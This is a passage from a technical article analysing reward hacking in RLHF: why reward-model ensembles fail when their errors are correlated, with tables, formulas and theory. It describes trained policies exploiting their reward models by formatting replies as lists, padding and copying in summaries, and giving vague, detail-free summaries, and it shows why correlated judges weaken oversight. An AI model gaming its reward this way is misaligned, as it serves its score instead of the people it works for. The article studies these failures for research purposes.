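| Helpfulness | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

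Pretrain ensembles came first in every row. The rule for combining scores mattered much less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, but the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation did slightly better on summaries with the smallest models.

The table also allows a comparison that Coste and colleagues did not make, between an ensemble and a single larger reward model with a similar total number of parameters. Five 770-million-parameter models have 3.85 billion parameters in total, somewhat more than a single 3-billion-parameter model. The pretrain ensemble of five matched the larger model on summaries (85.0% against 85.3%) and was slightly ahead on helpfulness (79.2% against 77.9%). Five 220-million-parameter models have 1.1 billion parameters in total, yet they lost to a single 770-million-parameter model by seven percentage points on summaries and narrowly on helpfulness.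 Gleave and Irving's suggestion of using several smaller networks therefore seems to work only if the networks aren't too small, though two tasks and three sizes are too few to show where the limit lies.

T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share their errors and overstate their performance. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the 3-billion-parameter models using a different judge, PaLM-2-Large, a language model not trained on this data. They prompted it to choose the better of two outputs, showing each pair in both orders. Single models were again significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than fine-tune ensembles on summaries, but not on helpfulness.

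### Reinforcement learning under two evaluators

Choosing among 64 outputs moves the policy by at most about 3.2 nats. Reinforcement learning moved it much further, and Eisenstein and colleagues saw true overoptimization there. They trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each KL penalty setting and evaluated the final version. The table gives the average T5-XXL score on Reddit summaries, with the penalty weakening from left to right. The ensembles again use the mean.

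| Size of each member | Reward | KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million | Fine-tune ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million | Pretrain ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | Single model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | Fine-tune ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million | Pretrain ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
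| 3 billion | Single model | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion | Fine-tune ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3 billion | Pretrain ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

Larger reward models and separate pretraining both delayed the decline in score. At the weakest penalty, the score fell for all three kinds of reward with 220 million parameters, for two of them with 770 million, and for none with 3 billion. On helpfulness, even the single 3-billion-parameter model eventually led to a small drop, from 2.32 to 2.25. With pretrain ensembles, the score fell only when the members had 220 million parameters.

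The advantage of separate pretraining is less consistent than it appears from the best-of-n results. In the 3-billion-parameter rows, the two kinds of ensemble are almost equal. With the median instead of the mean, the pretrain ensemble was ahead by 2.43 to 2.21 at the weakest penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on comparisons at equal KL divergence, where pretrain ensembles did better.

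Ensembles of medium-sized models matched or beat a single larger model. On summaries, the best score with the pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models was 2.04, compared with 1.73 with a single 3-billion-parameter model. On helpfulness, the two were about equal. Five 220-million-parameter models again did far worse than one 770-million-parameter model on summaries.

Evaluation with PaLM-2-Large also found pretrain ensembles better than or equal to the alternatives at lower KL divergence. But it showed more reward hacking than evaluation with T5-XXL did, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point. T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data, and its scores missed some of the hacking. PaLM-2-Large has its own biases, and no human graders checked either set of results.

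Ensembles brought only small gains on the factuality task, and the two kinds of ensemble hardly differed. Eisenstein and colleagues think that rewarding a single quality made it easy for every reward model to favour the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Lists, length, copying and omission

Eisenstein and colleagues looked by hand for changes in the policies' outputs, then measured those changes during training. They did this for policies trained against the mean of a pretrain ensemble and against each member alone, using 770-million-parameter reward models. They report five changes that the ensemble did not prevent.

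On the helpfulness task, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the preference data. In one conversation from the dataset, the user asks which villain from *The Lord of the Rings* the assistant has in mind, and the assistant names Sauron and offers to explain who he was. A policy that overuses lists might instead reply with a numbered list of villains, which would be worse because the question is about only one.

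The policy's Reddit summaries doubled in length. In the data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and both were much shorter than the policy's final summaries.

**Copying.** The summaries also copied longer stretches of the original post. In the first version of the paper, the longest shared stretch grew from 28.2 to 49.1 characters, which the revised version describes as a doubling. The preference data had a slight tendency toward longer copying, and training greatly amplified it.

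**Brevity and missing numbers.** On the factuality task, summaries quickly became shorter, and fewer of them contained any figures. These two of the five changes probably have the same cause, since each detail in a summary is another chance to be wrong. A summary of a news story about four brothers charged with fraud could give their ages, the period of the alleged offences and the month of the trial. A summary that says only "A footballer has appeared in court" is much less likely to contain an error, but it tells the reader very little.

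The copying may come from the labels. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that simply copied the opening sentences of the article. Its researchers blamed labellers under time pressure, who preferred copied text because they could check its accuracy quickly. Any reward model trained on such labels would learn to favour copying, whatever its pretraining.

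The lists are harder to explain, since preferred replies contained them no more often than rejected ones. Part of the explanation may be that a reward model can learn a bias from very little evidence. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data gave a reward model a strong bias towards a format. A difference that small would be hard to see in two rates of roughly 8%. The paper also found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models all favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. Changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content, and the paper found that both best-of-n and online preference training exploit these biases.

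The evidence on lists is also less uniform than in the other four cases. The rise to about 50% occurred when the policy was trained on the ensemble's mean and with three of the five members, but the other two members led to fewer lists. Eisenstein and colleagues show this analysis only for the mean, so using the minimum might have reduced the number of lists.

### Why no combining rule catches a shared preference

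If every member of an ensemble scores a bad answer B above a good answer A, then B also has the higher mean, median and minimum score. The minimum is higher because the member that gives B its lowest score gives A an even lower one. Any rule that never lowers the combined score when a member's score goes up will rank B at least as high as A.

Subtracting the standard deviation is an exception, since it can lower the combined score when one member's score rises. If all five members score A at 1.0 and score B at 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 5.0, the mean for B is 1.88 and the standard deviation is 1.56. B's combined score is then 0.32, below A's 1.0. But this works only when the members disagree, so it doesn't help when, as in the kettle example, they all overrate an answer by about the same amount.

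Disagreement among the members is therefore weak evidence about whether an ensemble is right. Afrin and Shihab point out that it can be low when the members share a large error, and high when their individual errors cancel in the average. For most of the hacks above, the members agreed on the direction of the preference, so the ensemble gave the policy no incentive to avoid the hack.

Even when every member of an ensemble rewards the same hack, it can matter how strongly each one does. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used ensembles of four reward models that differed only in their random seeds. With a variance penalty, answers grew almost to the maximum length the policy could write, as they did with a single reward model. When the lowest of the four scores was used instead, answers were shorter, though not necessarily better. The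 paper attributes the shorter answers to the caution of this rule. Another possible reason is that all four members favoured length to different degrees, in which case the lowest score would follow the member with the weakest preference.

The factuality hack would defeat even a perfect ensemble of this type. A vague summary does follow from the article, so the members' scores for factuality were largely correct. The mistake was to treat factuality as the whole of a summary's quality. More members, different pretraining or a stricter rule can't correct that, because the policy would still need a separate reward for informative detail.

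### Why the earlier result was more favourable

Coste and colleagues concluded from their simulated labels that cautious ensembles can prevent overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion, even though their reward models were larger (up to 3 billion parameters, compared with 1.3 billion) and some of their ensembles had separately pretrained members. Both differences were advantages, so neither can explain why they found more reward hacking.

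The source of the labels can probably explain the difference in results. In the simulated experiment, exploiting the gold model's errors didn't count as reward hacking, and the random label noise favoured no particular kind of answer. But human labels contain preferences that every ensemble member learns, such as a slight one for longer summaries.

The results for the combining rules fit this explanation. The cautious rules clearly beat the mean in several of Coste and colleagues' tests with random label noise. With human labels, the mean was usually as good as any other rule. Caution helps when members make different mistakes, but it helps much less when they share most of the remaining error.

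The amount of optimization is another likely factor, but only in reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, the two sets of results don't conflict, and Eisenstein and colleagues optimized less, stopping at 64 samples where Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500. In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues' main runs lasted 3,000. These step counts are only roughly comparable because the models and training settings differed. Eisenstein and colleagues add that following one run over time can be misleading, because a policy that has moved a certain distance from the start may not yet have found the highest reward available at that distance, and so may not yet have found the worst exploits.

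The two teams also measured different things. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on average gold scores and win rates, and printed a few sample answers. Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists, characters, copied text and numbers. A policy's average score can still rise when it writes half its replies as lists, particularly if the evaluator also gives lists higher scores.

Neither team varied only the source of the labels, so their results can't show how much each difference contributed. The labels seem the most important, because they can explain both why these particular hacks appeared and why the combining rules had little effect. Longer training would explain why the hacks became so pronounced, but not why separately pretrained models favoured the same ones.

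## How correlated errors cap what an ensemble can do

Most of the hacks in the T5 experiments survived averaging because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. When members share only part of their error, averaging removes the rest. A formula from survey statistics gives the amount removed, which depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. This correlation also limits how much adding more members can help.

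### The variance of an average

Suppose J reward models score answers to the same prompt on a common scale. Each score is the true reward plus an error, and each model's errors have variance s² across the answers. We ignore any error that adds the same amount to every answer, because it can't change which answer scores highest. Let ρ be the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all pairs.

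The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances. There are J variances of s² and J(J−1) covariances that average ρs². Dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J², so

Var(average error) = (J·s² + J(J−1)·ρ·s²) / J² = s²·(1/J + ρ·(J−1)/J).

With independent errors, this is s²/J and shrinks towards zero as members join. With a positive ρ it shrinks only to ρs².

The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

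effective number = J / (1 + (J−1)·ρ).

However large J becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

| ρ | 5 members | 20 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If each member's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent part, c has variance ρs², where s² is the variance of each member's error and ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. Averaging shrinks the independent parts but leaves c unchanged, and the other combining rules don't remove c either.

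The correlation between reward models' errors also depends on which answers they score. Models whose errors are nearly independent on the starting policy's answers may share a large error on answers that only an optimized policy writes.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Measuring the error correlation ρ requires knowing the right answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task with unusually rich labels, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, 100 people had given their answer, and Kohli counted the most common one as correct.

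The panel consisted of nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They voted and did not give scores, so each judge's error on an item is simply 0 or 1. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.07 to 2.31. An unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to 1/0.391, or about 2.56, independent votes. Groups of five averaged 1.96, so the last four judges added only about a fifth of a vote.

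All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Part of this overlap comes from a shared tendency to label items as contradictions when most annotators did not, which appeared in 26 of the 51 cases.

Some of these cases are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of items on which annotators disagreed most, and on average 35% of annotators chose the panel's answer. But difficulty doesn't explain most of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which keeps the effect of difficulty and removes any other link between judges, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

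The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent votes, the panel reached about 94%.

Choosing judges from different developers lowered the correlation between their errors only slightly. The average correlation was 0.389 for pairs from different developers and about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates that an algorithm inferred from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' performance and that of independent voters. A third method, which used the correlations themselves, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

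Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, much as a reward model does. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44, which made the panel equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. The panel chose correctly in 92.7% of cases, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

A newer benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found the same problem with a larger panel. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weak models alone could make a vote less accurate than the best model, but the models that failed a question also picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

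### When averaging does reach the ideal policy

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a much more favourable result for the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. They compare the policy that is optimal for the true reward with the one a developer actually gets, which is optimal for the average score of J reward models. The expected gap in true reward between the two policies shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/√J.

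The proof has two steps. First, the loss of true reward is at most

C × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (root mean square error of the average score),

where the last two factors refer to outputs of the starting policy. Second, the root mean square error falls as 1/√J. Squaring the average error produces J squared terms and J(J−1) products of two different members' errors. If the members are independent draws and each is right on average about every output, the expected value of these products is zero. Only the squared terms remain, and the mean square error is σ²/J, where σ² is that of one member.

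The constant C can be very large. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the proof gives C = e^(2B/β)/β. For B = 1, this is about 7.4 when β = 1 but about 4.9 billion when β = 0.1. The actual loss may be far below the bound, but when the KL penalty is weak (small β), the bound is too loose to be useful for any ensemble a developer could afford.

The assumption that members are right on average is a more serious limitation, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge it. They leave the effect of systematic bias to future work, but their own formulas show what happens. Suppose that members overrate an output y by b(y) on average. The mean square error of the average score is then

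(mean of b²) + (variance of one member around its expected score)/J.

As J grows, only the second term shrinks, and the policy converges to one that gives each output its ideal probability multiplied by e^(b/β), up to a common factor.

In the kettle example, the short, correct answer had a true reward of 1 and an average score of 1, while the long, wrong answer had a true reward of 0 and an average score of 3. Suppose that members added to the ensemble would also give the wrong answer an average score of 3, and that the starting policy writes the wrong answer 1% of the time and the correct one 99% of the time. The average true reward is then 0.99 before optimization, and the table shows it afterwards.

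| KL coefficient β | Policy trained on the true reward | Limit for an unlimited ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | more than 0.999 | 0.004 |

With a weak penalty, the unlimited ensemble produces a policy that almost always writes the wrong answer.

The bias b and the correlation ρ both describe error that the reward models share. Once the preference data and the pretrained network are fixed, fine-tuning runs with different seeds are independent draws, so the theorem's independence condition is easy to meet. Any error that the data and the network cause in every run then becomes part of b. In the variance formula, the same error appears as the correlation ρ.

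Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe one way training can allow such a bias. Labellers might compare helpful answers only with helpful answers, and refusals only with refusals. Adding 10 to the score of every refusal would then leave the training loss unchanged, because both scores in each pair of refusals would rise equally. Averaging evens out the differences between members if the random seed determines how each one scores refusals relative to helpful answers, but it preserves the error if the pretrained network biases them all in the same direction.

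### Disagreement and the error it misses

If a developer could estimate the shared error from the members' scores, it would be possible to correct for it. Afrin and Shihab's proof, which came up with the kettle example, rules this out. Afrin and Shihab also calculate what disagreement does measure. If the members have a common zero point, the variance of their scores for an answer is on average

s²·(1−ρ)·(J−1)/J.

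The disagreement among members and the variance of their average error add up to s², the error variance of a single member. Averaging removes the part that is visible as disagreement and leaves the rest, which is invisible. With five members and s² = 1, a correlation of 0.2 between their errors gives a disagreement of 0.64 and leaves an error variance of 0.36. A correlation of 0.8 gives a disagreement of 0.16 and leaves 0.84. So when members are of equal quality, an ensemble whose members disagree less is less reliable.

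Measuring the shared error requires an outside estimate of quality, such as a human grade or an answer key. Afrin and Shihab call this an anchor, and they show that a noisy anchor makes the members look more alike than they are. A researcher estimates each member's error by subtracting the anchor from its score, so any mistake in the anchor enters every estimate and looks like a shared error. In their simulation, the average error had a true variance of 0.625, but an anchor with a noise variance of 0.5 raised the estimate to 1.12.

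Two anchors with unrelated mistakes solve the problem in theory. The researcher estimates the errors once with each anchor and takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates, in which the anchors' noise cancels on average. In the simulation this gave 0.623. Real anchors with unrelated mistakes are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as anchors. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor measure of quality on open-ended prompts.

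The same problem affects Kohli's estimate. Where the most common human label is wrong, judges who answer correctly all count as wrong together.

### How many samples an ensemble can withstand

Variance describes typical answers, but best-of-n selects an unusual one. Afrin and Shihab therefore bound the error of the selected answer. Suppose that the error of the combined score has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive t, the expected value of the largest error among n answers is at most

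(log n)/t + t·v/2.

The best choice of t turns this into

√(2·v·log n).

The selected answer's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates. On average, its score therefore overstates its true reward by at most the average largest error, apart from any constant that all answers share. Its true reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that average.

If the errors are normally distributed, an ensemble has v = s² divided by the effective number of members. The bound then has the same value for a single reward model with n₁ samples and an ensemble with n₂ samples when

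log n₂ = (effective number) × log n₁, or n₂ = n₁^(effective number).

An ensemble of five reward models with ρ = 0.5 has an effective number of 1.67. Choosing among 100 answers with one reward model therefore corresponds to choosing among 100^1.67, or about 2,150, with the ensemble. Under the KL formula for best-of-n, this raises the divergence from 3.6 nats to 6.7. The table gives the number of ensemble samples that corresponds to 100 with a single reward model.

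| ρ | 5 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | no limit |
| 0.25 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0.5 | 2,150 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 316 | 464 |
| 0.9 | 149 | 167 |

When the correlation between members' errors is ρ = 0.5, an ensemble of any size does no better than a single reward model with half the error variance. At any positive correlation, the bound on overstatement still grows with the number of samples, so this kind of ensemble increases the number of samples needed to reach a given overstatement but does not prevent it.

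These figures compare upper limits and don't predict where true reward will peak. If the errors were normal and independent of quality, this would be the regressional case, in which true reward never falls, so the bound's assumptions rule out the causes of a fall. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the limit on the error's tails holds for each new answer given everything that came before. They say the extension doesn't cover a policy that changes through training if this condition fails, so it offers little assurance for reinforcement learning.

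Afrin and Shihab's main experiment with real reward models was small. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and five existing reward models scored them. The final results come from 120 of these problems. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible combinations of the reward models, so a difference between using one model and using all five couldn't come from a lucky choice of model.

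The average of all five reward models picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single models on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overstatement by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139) on the paper's calibrated scale. No other combining rule clearly beat the plain average. The minimum, the uncertainty penalty and a rule that weighted members by their error covariances each scored 0.8 points higher than it, with an interval from −1.7 to 4.2. These figures are rough, because only 41% of the problems had any correct answer among the 32.

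Afrin and Shihab also designed a certificate, a procedure that uses a set of graded answers to guarantee a limit on overstatement. On the same problems, the certificate was valid but uninformative, because the limit was no tighter than the score range already implied. They had only 80 pairs of answers from which to estimate the variance, so the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. They calculate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

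In an earlier test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models from three families scored the answers of two small language models. Their effective number was only about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 under the formula. The anchor was another reward model, so its noise probably inflated the correlation. The work is a preprint, and none of its experiments used policies or reward models near the size of current ones.

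### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

If errors become more alike as models improve, the limit of 1/ρ will fall over time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for this trend in hundreds of language models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

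| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues then used regression to separate the effects of several features. On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, having the same developer added about 7 points, the same increase in accuracy added about 5, and a shared architecture added about 8. Accurate models therefore agreed more on their mistakes even when they shared neither developer nor architecture.

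A third dataset is closer to reward modelling because the models gave numerical ratings. Twenty language models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues subtracted human ratings to obtain each model's error. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65, which would limit any ensemble of them to about 1.5 effective members. However, the human ratings are subjective, and any noise in them makes the models' errors look more alike.

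Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It starts from the probability that two models choose the same option and compares this with the agreement expected from two independent models of equal accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

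Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on the right option 49% of the time and on the same wrong one 3% of the time, or 52% in total. If they agree 76% of the time, that is 24 points above 52%, out of a possible 48, so their similarity is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both question sets, similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

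They also found that language-model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after correction for the graded model's accuracy. A gold reward model from a different developer may therefore still miss the proxy's mistakes.

The trend may have other explanations. Both comparisons assume that independent models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. But capable models can rule out the absurd options, so two of them may choose the same plausible wrong one without having learned the same misconception. Some answer keys also contain mistakes, so accurate models are marked wrong together when they give the right answer. Goel and colleagues found only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend, but they don't claim to know its cause.

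Whether the trend extends to reward models is also uncertain. An optimized policy can write anything, rather than choosing from the few fixed options of a multiple-choice question. In the T5 experiments, separately pretrained reward models showed no sign of converging as they grew, but the largest had only 3 billion parameters, and all had the same architecture and source of pretraining text.

Even if errors become more alike as reward models improve, better members still make a better ensemble because their individual errors shrink. In an invented example, small reward models have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4, while large ones have an error variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6. An average of five small models has an error variance of 0.52, slightly worse than one large model alone, while an average of five large models has an error variance of 0.34. Averaging five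 models instead of using one removes 48% of the error variance for the small models but only 32% for the large ones, so the ensemble adds less as its members improve.

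## Why every finite reward model must extrapolate

The limits described so far depend on how particular reward models behave, but a more general argument holds that no number of parameters or ensemble members can guarantee safety from reward hacking. People can label only a tiny fraction of the outputs a policy could write. The reward model's scores for the rest depend on its architecture and pretraining. Optimization then pushes the policy toward outputs whose unchecked scores are too high.

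### More texts than anyone could label

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000^200, or about 10^940, possible texts of 200 words. A preference dataset has perhaps 10^5 to 10^7 labelled pairs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* counts more than 10^2000 possible token sequences and calls searching them all intractable.

The raw count exaggerates the problem, because almost all of these texts are gibberish that no useful policy would write. But even if only two words made sense at each position, there would be 2^200, or about 10^60, sensible texts. If each of ten million labelled pairs determined the scores of a trillion similar texts, the labels would still cover only about one sensible text in 10^41.

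Spot checks don't rule out serious scoring errors either. Suppose a developer checks 100,000 random outputs of the starting policy and finds no serious scoring error. The developer can then be 95% confident that the share of badly scored outputs is below about 3 in 100,000. If the true share were that high, best-of-n with 60,000 samples would draw at least one such output 83% of the time, and would select it if the reward model overrated it enough to rank it first.

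The count shows only that nearly every score comes from generalization. The scores of unlabelled texts can still be correct, just as a pupil who learns long addition from a few hundred sums can correctly add numbers that appeared in none of them.

### What determines the unlabelled scores

The scalar head computes a weighted sum of the pretrained network's features. A Llama network with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 of these features. Liu and colleagues show that if the network stays frozen, training the reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two outputs in each pair.

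A hundred thousand comparisons may be enough to estimate 4,096 weights well. But the model must use those weights to score every possible text, and if they are the only weights trained, the features of each text depend entirely on pretraining. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, so the comparisons also shape the features. Training must then fit billions of parameters to the comparisons, and many different settings fit about equally well. The starting weights and the random seed affect which of these settings training reaches, so the T5 reward models could be almost equally accurate on held-out pairs and still choose different summaries.

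Architecture alone can also determine what a network does far from its data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies classifiers built from ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so an input moving away from the training data in a straight line eventually enters one last piece and stays there. Within that piece, the score of each class changes at a constant rate. The gap between the top class and the others almost always grows without limit, so the classifier's confidence approaches 100%, whatever the training labels were.

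This result doesn't carry over directly to reward models for text. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence can't become arbitrarily high when the inputs have a bounded range. Text is even more restricted, because each token corresponds to one of a finite set of vectors, which can't be scaled up, and the context window limits the text's length. The attention and normalization layers in language models also aren't piecewise linear. The theorem still clearly shows that a network's behaviour far from the data can depend very little on the labels.

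### How selection finds the overrated outputs

Even if a reward model's extrapolation errors cancel on average across random outputs, an optimizer will produce more of the outputs that the model overrates and fewer of those it underrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes this search for high scores in a general hypothesis about reward hacking.

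An ensemble does not have to share an extreme error for this to happen. Suppose five reward models have learned from answers of 50 to 200 words, among which the longer answer was always better. Each scores an answer by its length L, in hundreds of words, multiplied by its own slope. The slopes are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so all five rank every training pair correctly. True quality peaks at 200 words. The combined scores are

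mean = L

minimum = 0.8L

mean − standard deviation = 0.86L

mean − 0.5 · variance = L − 0.01L².

For true quality, the table uses the invented formula (L/2) · e^(1 − L/2).

| Words | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 0.74 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
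| 5,000 | 0.00 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 25.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 85.9 | 0.0 |

The mean, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation all keep rising as answers get longer. Disagreement between the models also grows, but only in proportion to the score, so the standard deviation is always 14% of the mean. A developer would have to subtract more than seven standard deviations to make longer answers score lower. The variance grows with the square of the length, so a variance penalty eventually outweighs the mean, but with λ = 0.5 the combined score doesn't peak until 5,000 words, 25 times the ideal length.

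With λ = 12.5 the peak would be at exactly 200 words, but the labels provide no evidence for that value. Adding ensemble members with slopes in the same range wouldn't help, and a larger reward model would help only if the labels already showed that the benefit of extra length shrinks.

### Proxies that are safe to optimize

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders by average reward. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy with a higher average proxy reward never lowers the average true reward.

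This is a very strict condition, as an invented example with three answers shows.

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The proxy ranks all three answers correctly. A policy that always writes B has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 2, while one that picks A or C by coin toss averages 1.5 on both. The first policy therefore has a higher proxy reward than the second but a lower true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

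Skalse and colleagues prove that proxy rewards are normally hackable. If the policies' action probabilities can vary freely, even within a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. For a single prompt, ranking all policies identically means that the proxy is the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The result also holds if we consider only policies with nearly the best possible reward, or only nearly deterministic policies.

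With only finitely many policies to choose from, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe even though it ignores the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

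The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which holds for text generation with a length limit. But it doesn't account for how likely training is to reach the policies in question. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. Since almost any learned reward model is hackable in this sense, we can't use the theorem to tell a good one from a bad one or to measure how much an ensemble helps.

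*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition of hackability from Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the three-answer example, always writing C maximizes both rewards, so the proxy is not hackable. This definition is closer to what developers need, because they can accept an imperfect proxy if optimizing it leaves them better off.

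### Qualities that the score ignores

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. All the attributes, included and omitted, compete for limited resources, so the agent gains by taking resources from the omitted ones. If its optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

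Their example is a recommendation system with four valuable attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the designers reward only revenue and engagement, the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), and no attribute can fall below zero. The starting values and the floor are invented.

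| State | Proxy: revenue + engagement | True value: all four |
|---|---|---|
| Start (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| Midway (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| End (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True value first rises and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that the loss can become arbitrarily large. This requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The example doesn't meet the second condition because no omitted attribute can fall below zero, so the loss stays limited. The amount of useful detail in a summary also can't fall below zero.

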